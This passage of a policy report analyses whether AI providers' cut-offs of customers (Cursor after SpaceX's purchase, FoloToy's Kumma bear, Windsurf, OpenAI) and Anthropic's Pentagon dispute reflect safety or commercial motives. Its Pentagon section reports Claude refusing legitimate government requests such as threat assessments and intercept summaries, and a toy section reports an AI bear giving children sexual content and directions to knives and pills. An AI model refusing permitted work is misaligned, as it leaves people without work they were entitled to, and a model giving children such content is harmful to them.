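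Cursor is a tool in which AI models write, edit and review software. Developers can choose models from several companies, which helped make it popular, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock. SpaceX had merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, in February. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The purchase closed on 14 August, which made OpenAI a supplier to a direct rival.

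Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, it proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed. Until then Cursor could keep the models it already had, but it would get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and cited two earlier breaches by companies that are now part of SpaceX. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), that admission concerned distillation, in which xAI had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own.

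OpenAI also gave a reason closer to safety. It said its models' growing abilities gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, whose development it had recently slowed over cybersecurity concerns. It said it usually relies on custom contracts with large partners to secure compliance and "safety at scale". But it didn't accuse Cursor of any breach or name a safety practice that Cursor lacked.

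OpenAI may have meant the notice as a bargaining move from the start. Its contract with Cursor gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. If OpenAI had opened talks without giving notice, it might have lost this right before the talks ended. It would therefore have sent the same letter in August whether it wanted better terms or wanted to leave.

The cut-off would also have been partial. On its help page, OpenAI told developers that they could keep using its models inside Cursor with their own API keys, through the Codex extension or through a cloud service such as Bedrock. These routes didn't cover Cursor's autocomplete, background agents or automatic choice of model. Developers using their own keys would have had accounts that OpenAI could suspend individually, but they would also have become its direct customers, so the arrangement fits a commercial motive as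 well as it fits OpenAI's worry about compliance.

### How much Cursor stood to lose

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor and now an executive at SpaceX, wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's "user traffic". Engadget reported this as 5% of customers, which is a different measure. If all users sent the same number of requests, and only one in ten used OpenAI's models, for half of their requests, those models would handle 5% of the traffic. If a third of those users left, Cursor would lose about 3% of its users. If every user instead sent 5% of their requests to OpenAI's models, they might all accept another model and stay.

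Truell had reason to make the number sound small, since he was reassuring customers and negotiating with OpenAI. The figure also doesn't include the value of offering every major model. Truell wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure for its business.

Still, Cursor had good substitutes. It had released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI division in July and offered it on every plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) therefore concluded that OpenAI had less leverage than it appeared to have. Within hours of the notice, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that Anthropic would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Musk responded that he "couldn't care less". But Truell said that Cursor was talking to OpenAI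 to resolve the matter, so the people running the product evidently cared about losing OpenAI's models.

Withholding Astra may have put more pressure on Cursor than the deadline did. The loss of 5% of today's traffic happens once, and substitutes can largely make up for it. But a coding tool without the newest OpenAI models becomes less attractive as competitors add them. Its customers may also want Astra even if they rarely used OpenAI's older models, and the 5% figure doesn't measure that demand.

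Developers who had built their work around Cursor had no part in the bargaining. European rules let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice, but The Next Web pointed out that they don't protect customers whose provider withdraws. Nobody has settled whether the rules cover access to a model through an API. For now, a European developer's protection against suddenly losing access depends mostly on contracts between other companies.

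### The December agreement

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to the French technology site Clubic. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool and added Astra. Grok Build said it would offer the whole GPT-6 family and remained committed to supporting other companies' models.

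According to Reuters (2026), OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections governing the use of its models and their outputs, alongside improvements to its own safeguards. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as also crediting "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams. Neither company has published the protections, described the technical work or disclosed the financial terms.

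One reading is that the threat worked. In August OpenAI lacked assurance about how SpaceX would use its technology, and in December OpenAI announced protections on that subject. SpaceX had little reason to reopen the contract before the notice, and it stood to gain Astra by agreeing. On this reading, OpenAI extended the deadline because the talks were going well and a cut-off would have hurt developers needlessly.

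The other reading is that OpenAI backed down. It let its own deadline pass and, despite having publicly called the company untrustworthy, gave it access to a more capable model than the one it had planned to take away. Clubic relays several guesses about the reasons from the news site TechCrunch, which neither OpenAI nor SpaceX has confirmed. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular coding tool before going public, and SpaceX may have wanted to protect the product it had just bought. SpaceX may also have hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

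Commercial motives could also explain the original notice. The research firm IDC (2026) argued in September that OpenAI was strengthening Codex by removing its models from a leading competing tool. The reversal makes this explanation less convincing, because a company determined to move developers to Codex would be unlikely to put Astra into Grok Build. But OpenAI could have started with that plan and later decided that the lost sales were too costly, or it could have received good terms for dropping the plan.

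OpenAI's own description is also consistent with neither side having given in. If the technical progress consisted of better ways to detect distillation or block dangerous requests, OpenAI could now supply SpaceX without trusting it any more than before. SpaceX might have helped install these safeguards, for example by passing OpenAI more information about each user, but OpenAI would have done most of the work.

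The notice probably led to a renegotiation, since Truell confirmed talks straight away and the final agreement contained new terms. It is much less clear that SpaceX now does anything differently to prevent harm. The protections seem mainly to concern distillation, given the emphasis on outputs and xAI's history. Limiting distillation can help safety, because a distilled model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, but it also protects OpenAI from a competitor. It wouldn't make Grok Build better at detecting users who are writing malware.

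The contract would show what SpaceX promised, but someone would have to examine how SpaceX trains Grok to find out whether it kept the promise. If OpenAI also asked the maker of an independent coding tool with equal access to Astra for the same protections, concern about the model would explain the request better than rivalry with Musk.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

FoloToy, a small toy maker in Singapore, sells a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that talks to children through an AI model. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of Kumma and other AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers introduced a sexual topic, the bear discussed it in graphic detail and brought up other sexual topics. It also told them where to find knives, pills and matches.

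OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. It told OPB that FoloToy had violated its policies, which forbid using its services to endanger or sexualise minors (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. At about the time OpenAI confirmed the suspension, FoloToy extended the withdrawal to all its products, as Futurism reported, and announced a safety audit of them.

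Kumma was back on sale about a week later. FoloToy said it had spent a full week on review and testing, upgraded its content moderation and child-safety safeguards, and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system. If this is accurate, FoloToy changed its own practices, as leverage requires. But the only account of the audit came from FoloToy, which had a strong interest in resuming sales before Christmas. It named no outside auditor and published no test results that would let anyone compare the bear before and after.

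Reports that FoloToy regained access to OpenAI's models are also shakier than they first appear. Journalists who checked the company's website and customer portal during the week when sales resumed found three different answers:

- Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 among the models that customers could choose.
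- Gizmodo found a statement that the toys ran on GPT-4o, the model behind the worst conversations.
- AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* found that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

Some of these pages may have been out of date, or FoloToy may have used more than one supplier. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had formally lifted the suspension.

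The uncertainty matters because the two outcomes have different implications for leverage. If OpenAI restored access after a week, FoloToy's internal review satisfied it, and a customer facing suspension could expect to return without outside checks. If FoloToy moved to Coze, it replaced its main supplier in about two weeks and kept selling the same bear at the same price. In that case, the suspension cost FoloToy little more than a week's sales, and OpenAI lost whatever influence it had over the toy.

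Even before the suspension, FoloToy let customers run Kumma on models from other companies. According to Landymore, Kumma gave the advice about knives, pills and matches in tests that used a model from the French developer Mistral. Better filters at OpenAI would not have prevented those answers, but FoloToy could have prevented them by checking every answer before the bear spoke it, whichever model produced it. A provider would need leverage to get a customer to adopt this kind of practice, and a customer with several suppliers has less reason to adopt it for any one of them.

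Besides OpenAI's suspension, FoloToy faced the consumer group's findings and hostile press coverage just before the holidays. The findings and coverage alone might have led to its first promise to withdraw Kumma and to the audit. The wider halt to sales is the step most likely to have resulted from OpenAI's suspension because the two came so close together, but the bad publicity was growing at the same time.

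Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal later wrote to FoloToy and other toy companies with questions about their safeguards that an independent check would have had to answer. FoloToy replied that it used various measures to reduce inappropriate content. Blackburn's office then sent further questions to be answered by 25 February 2026, including whether FoloToy kept transcripts of children's conversations and for how long. The children's advocacy group Fairplay published a letter asking the companies to release their answers. A false written answer to a senator carries more risk than a false press statement, but answering the questions didn't require anyone to open the bear and test it.

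OpenAI seems to have learned of the problem largely through publicity. The conversations ran through its model, so it was better placed to find them than a consumer group that had to buy the toy, yet it announced the suspension only after the group had published its report. OpenAI may have missed the conversations, or it may have seen them without knowing that a child's toy was involved.

### Windsurf and Anthropic's restriction of OpenAI

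Anthropic's disputes in 2025 had little to do with its customers' safety practices. That spring, the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a code editor. In June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all its direct supply of several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for long-term partners.

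Windsurf let its users bring their own Anthropic keys and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf then fell through, and another AI company, Cognition, bought it in July. Cognition announced that Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models. Access returned because the owner had changed, and better safety practices would not have prevented the loss of supply in June.

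In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products. According to *Wired*, OpenAI had also been comparing its own models with Claude, including on prompts about self-harm and child sexual abuse. OpenAI called such testing standard industry practice and said it was disappointed, since its own API remained open to Anthropic.

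A commercial cut-off like this can get in the way of safety work, because a developer that can see how a rival's model handles a dangerous request may discover that its own model does worse. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it tried to separate from product development. Later that month the two companies published tests they had run on each other's models earlier in the summer. They had agreed to those tests without either threatening the other.

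Rivalry appears to be only part of the explanation. Anthropic stopped supplying an editor that OpenAI seemed about to own, but a year later it promised more capacity to Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, even though SpaceX also develops frontier models. Anthropic already had a partnership with SpaceX and reportedly rented its data centres, and a provider that depends on a rival for computing power has a good reason not to cut it off.

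### Telling safety from commerce

| Case | Stated reason | Dependence on the provider | Practice changed | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | Doubts that the new owner would respect its terms; accountability for Astra | About 5% of user traffic, by Cursor's account; demand for Astra unknown | New protections for models and outputs, with no details | None |
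| OpenAI and FoloToy, 2025 | Breach of rules protecting minors | OpenAI's GPT-4o was the default; customers could choose other models | A week-long review and stronger safeguards, by FoloToy's account | None; reports conflict on which model it used afterwards |
| Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | Expected sale to OpenAI; scarce computing capacity | No published share; other models were available | None requested; supply returned under a different owner | Not applicable |
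| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Use of Claude by a competitor's staff | Low for products, since OpenAI has its own models; greater for comparative testing | OpenAI lost general access; Anthropic said safety testing could continue | Published joint tests show cooperation, not compliance with Anthropic's terms |

FoloToy is the clearest case involving safety because OpenAI objected to something the product had done to its testers. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in suspending the company. Futurism noted that OpenAI was entering a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toy makers, and a scandal over a talking bear would have hurt that business. OpenAI also gave up very little revenue by suspending a small company. Suspending Mattel over a similar failure would be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities.

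The speed of a cut-off is weaker evidence than it seems of how urgent a danger the provider saw. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days but planned to keep supplying Cursor for eleven weeks. That doesn't necessarily mean it saw no urgent danger at Cursor, because its safety argument there concerned Astra, which it withheld at once. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice, although nobody had alleged any danger.

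The conditions the customer had to meet to regain access would be more informative. A provider that wants safer practice can name the measure it requires, check that the customer has adopted it, and then restore access. None of these providers published such a condition. FoloToy may have received one privately, and the protections in the Grok Build agreement may amount to one, but another company reading about these cases would not learn what to change to keep its own access.

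Cutting customers off for commercial reasons also weakens later threats to do so over safety, because a customer with good safety practices can still lose the model after a takeover. If an independent code-editor company that followed the Windsurf and Cursor disputes only wanted to keep its product running, it would probably do better to spend money on adding a second supplier than on checking for misuse.

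### Compliance and failures that never become cases

All four disputes became public because someone had a reason to publicise them. OpenAI itself announced its decision on Cursor, a consumer group exposed FoloToy, Windsurf's chief executive complained online, and *Wired* reported the dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI. A customer that receives a warning, adds a missing age check and keeps using the model has no reason to tell anyone. The provider usually has no reason to either, since an announcement would embarrass a paying customer.

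Providers can also ignore breaches without publicity. Suppose two providers each find 100 customers without a required safeguard. One sends warnings, 97 customers comply, and it suspends the other three. The other suspends three customers that have already been in the news and ignores the rest. Both produce three public cases, but the first has changed the practices of 97 companies and the second may have changed none. Counting news reports can't distinguish the two providers or show whether the public cases make leverage look stronger or weaker than it is.

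There is some evidence that checking is weak in the toy market. In another report on AI toys, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys* (March 2026), PIRG found more than 20 that ran on OpenAI's models, according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. The toy makers were not necessarily breaking the rules, because OpenAI's guidance for developers allows products for minors and recommends safeguards. But FoloToy was one of many companies with similar products, and OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy had not driven the others away.

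PIRG also signed up as a developer with five providers. Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. On three of the platforms, the testers built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes each time.

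Most of these providers therefore missed the chance to set conditions before granting access. The testers only built simulations, so monitoring might still have caught a dangerous toy that was sold to thousands of families. Anthropic's question is also easy to answer falsely. But a provider that never asks whether a product is for children has to infer this from the conversations before it can enforce any rule about children.

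Bargaining with the largest customers is even harder to observe. OpenAI said that it typically uses custom contracts with partners of SpaceX's size, so the conditions that affect the most users are likely to be in contracts that only the two parties have read. The Cursor dispute became visible because the contract changed hands between hostile companies. A friendlier partner might have accepted or refused the same protections without outsiders noticing.

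Providers could make these hidden cases countable without naming customers if they published how many business customers they warned about a missing safety practice, how many then adopted it, how they checked that it was adopted, and how many customers lost access or left. Separate figures for large customers would show whether providers enforce their rules on companies whose loss would hurt them financially.

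## Governments as customers and gatekeepers: the Anthropic case

Providers usually bargain with their largest customers in private, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon went to court, where emails, contract terms and sworn statements became public. Anthropic wanted the US military to accept two limits on its use of Claude. The military persuaded Anthropic to give up most of its other limits, then excluded the company for keeping those two.

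### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War) used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

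The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. Anthropic also couldn't alter an installed model or shut it down. In the earlier calculation, the chance that Anthropic would find a breach and act on it was close to zero, however much the Pentagon valued Claude.

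The Pentagon initially seemed comfortable with the arrangement. While both limits applied, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. This is weak evidence of leverage, though, because the military may not have planned to do anything the limits would have blocked.

### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop the bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous warfare.

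Anthropic thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It objected to surveillance partly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law might permit too much. As models improve, the reliability argument should weaken, but the surveillance argument may become stronger.

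Anthropic's offer of flexibility seems to have made the dispute worse. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders discussed exceptions at a meeting in December, and that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request one. He later described this as an "approval role" in military operations. Commanders would find this harder to plan around than a fixed ban, because they wouldn't know in advance whether Anthropic would agree.

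On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would then have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one, so more than the use of Claude was at stake.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

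The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The threat of compulsion also undermines the bargaining theory's basic assumption that a provider can refuse to supply its model.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

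The phase-out suggests that losing Claude overnight would have disrupted the Pentagon's work. But Anthropic could not switch off the installed models, so the Pentagon could choose when to face that disruption.

### What Anthropic could know about the Venezuela operation

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Claude's use in an overseas operation became part of the dispute, and Anthropic gave the court press reports that identified the operation as Maduro's capture. RedState is a partisan outlet, but this detail does not help either side much.

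Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software company working for the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop that use. Neither side disputed that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

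Some later accounts describe a sharper conflict. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the appeal court's ruling, refers to evidence that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. This account is hard to reconcile with Amodei's assurance, or with the statement in Michael's own memorandum that the existing terms clearly permitted the use.

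None of these accounts establishes what Claude did in the operation. Anthropic could not have found out from its own systems and would have had to rely on contractors, officials or the press. Asking was risky, because Michael's memorandum cited the executive's question as one reason to consider Anthropic a threat.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of the two procurement laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin considered the other law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

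Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as a law about covert acts and hacking. A company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on certain contract terms.

The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced undisputed evidence that it did not have the access to do so, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested every new model before use. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin answered that many other technology suppliers could introduce flaws in the same way, and that the Pentagon decided when to install a new model.

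The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage. They had continued to negotiate after the designation, and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. News reports cited in her order said that the National Security Agency had started using Mythos.

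Lin set aside the designation under section 3252 and blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. The government had conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott. But her ruling did not require the military to accept Anthropic's terms, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The appeal court's ruling

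The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reproduces a passage that wrongly credits Henderson with the majority opinion.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority started from Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks, and reasoned that training a model to refuse tasks manipulates it. Judge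 Katsas did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", RedState reported, but he held that the law applies to what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive.

The majority reasoned that the two contractual limits created a technical risk because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce contractual restrictions by training the model (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). A defence system that relied on Claude might therefore fail when the military needed it. Lin had focused on the installed model, which Anthropic couldn't change, while the majority was more concerned about what Anthropic might build into Claude.

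That reasoning is a problem for any provider that hopes to influence the government. After a provider hands over a copy of its model, most of its remaining leverage comes from controlling the next version, and the majority treated much the same control as a security risk.

The majority also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government requests. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency was dissatisfied. According to PJ Media, the appellate record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

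None of these examples clearly involves mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so they are better evidence that general safeguards can obstruct legitimate work than that the two disputed limits had obstructed it. Even a buyer that accepted both limits would have reason to worry about a model that refused to summarise an intercept with violent content.

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have used milder measures. The court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The court also rejected the claim of retaliation. Because the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic throughout the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term.

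Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute, so she would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

*National Law Review* extends the reasoning to a software company that can suspend a customer for not paying its bills. Such a company can "deny" the government access, so the Pentagon might be able to designate it too. The court didn't decide such a case, but the example matters for AI providers because suspension is their main way to enforce usage policies.

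| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to Henderson |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
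| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The rulings can coexist because they apply different laws. The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, but held that section 4713 didn't require one. The two courts disagree more directly about why the government acted, although Lin also ruled on the government-wide ban and the boycott, which went much further than excluding Anthropic from military work.

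### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent already sets out an alternative reading of the law that the full court could adopt.

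The California case is also unfinished. In October it was still before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

The practical reach of the exclusion was uncertain too. Steptoe noted on 19 October that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the federal contracting database, a step needed to apply the exclusion broadly. Contractors also have to work out which uses of Claude count as part of a military contract, such as its use in an accounting tool that supports both military and civilian work. *National Law Review* predicts that some contractors will avoid the problem by dropping Anthropic's products entirely, so Anthropic could lose civilian business that the exclusion doesn't cover.

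### Rival suppliers and technical limits

Hegseth's January order covered every Pentagon contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and any other supplier faced the same demand. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with the department collapsed. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

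An angry memo from a competitor is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work. But unlike Anthropic's contractual limits, a safety layer is a technical safeguard and would not depend on the military's honesty.

The supplier keeps more control if it runs the safeguard itself. OpenAI could then interrupt a military operation, which is what officials said they feared from Anthropic. If the Pentagon runs the safeguard, the military may be able to change it or turn it off.

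The safeguard also adds little to an "all lawful uses" clause unless it blocks something lawful. If it does, it may be riskier for the supplier than a written ban under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because it changes what the product does. The Pentagon could accept such a safeguard today and cite it as a supply-chain risk after a later disagreement. Suppliers therefore have an incentive to choose safeguards that the military already wants, and these provide no evidence about leverage.

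The companies' willingness to sell also didn't reflect the views of all their staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Former military leaders and civil liberties groups also filed in support. This didn't change the Pentagon's alternatives, because it needed only the companies to agree.

If every leading supplier had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have lost much more by refusing them. It could still have turned to open-weight models or threatened to compel supply. In practice it did not need to, because Hegseth could point to other vendors that had never raised the issue.

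### A veto or a refusal

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the government's side as the buyer. He filed a brief supporting the administration and works for the America First Policy Institute, which favours it. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful uses of a system that military operations depend on.

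There is a good democratic argument for this view, because elected officials, Congress and the courts are supposed to decide what the military may do, and voters can't remove a company's executives. There is also a practical argument, because an army can't safely build its plans around a system if it has to guess when the system will refuse. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Katsas wrote of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

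The best argument for the supplier is that a use can be lawful and still unsafe. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it may know better than military commanders how often the model makes mistakes. The law might allow the military to let an unreliable model choose targets, but a company shouldn't have to take part. Anthropic also stated its two limits in advance and didn't claim a right to approve each mission. The proposed calls for exceptions are the weakest part of its case, because they would have involved the company in decisions during operations.

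Both arguments support the Pentagon's right to refuse to buy a restricted model and Anthropic's right to refuse to sell an unrestricted one. But the Pentagon ended the relationship using a rarely invoked security law instead of ordinary procurement rules, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment points out. Worries about reliability are a good reason to keep Claude out of a weapons system, but they don't explain why a military contractor should stop using it for unrelated civilian work. The government itself stopped defending that part of Hegseth's order.

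### When the government decides who gets a model

The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, and the US government can also restrict supply to everyone else. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a government directive. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was available only to approved customers. American officials reportedly asked for new models to be withheld from the UK AI Security Institute.

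A forced withdrawal weakens the provider's influence, as does any cut-off that affects compliant customers. Suppose the app developer in the earlier example faces a 30% chance each year that a government order ends everyone's access. Its safety practices can then affect whether it keeps the model in only the other 70% of cases, so the most it would spend on them falls from 4 to 2.8.

A list of approved customers could have the opposite effect. If a company can get a model only by showing the government that it has secure systems and careful staff, it has a strong reason to improve both. It can't avoid the requirement by switching to another American provider if the government applies the same list to all of them. But this leverage belongs mainly to the government, and it promotes safety only if safety determines who gets approved. Officials could instead choose customers for their nationality,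 political loyalty or usefulness to the state.

Researchers would need to know the criteria for such a list, and what the approved companies changed to meet them, to tell whether the list affected companies' practices or selected companies that already met the criteria.

The reported request about the UK institute is different because the institute evaluates models and needs access to test them. Withholding new models from it would prevent a safety practice rather than encourage one. A government might have security reasons to limit who sees an unreleased model, even among allies, but fewer people outside the company and its home government could then check claims about the model's dangers. The reported request is not evidence that any provider complied.

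### An unusually powerful buyer

Most of the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic came from the government's power over the company's other business. Hospitals, software companies and most other customers lack that power. Anthropic estimated that reinstating all the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", while the July contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. Even a $2 billion loss would be about 20 times the contract's maximum annual value.

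Judges are also reluctant to interfere in military decisions, which gives the government an advantage that an ordinary customer in a contract dispute could not expect. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

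Some of Anthropic's difficulties would arise with other customers. A bank could break a contractual limit just as easily if it ran the model where the provider couldn't see the prompts. A hospital would also worry that the model might refuse a legitimate request in an emergency. The provider could reduce this worry by stating exactly which tasks the model refuses and letting the hospital test the model first. This would make the hospital more willing to accept restrictions, but it wouldn't help the provider find breaches.

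The case also complicates the prediction that providers are least willing to stand up to their largest customers. Anthropic was plainly not bluffing when it refused, and it risked far more than the value of the contract to keep its two limits. It may also have had commercial reasons, since its reputation for safety helps it attract staff and customers.

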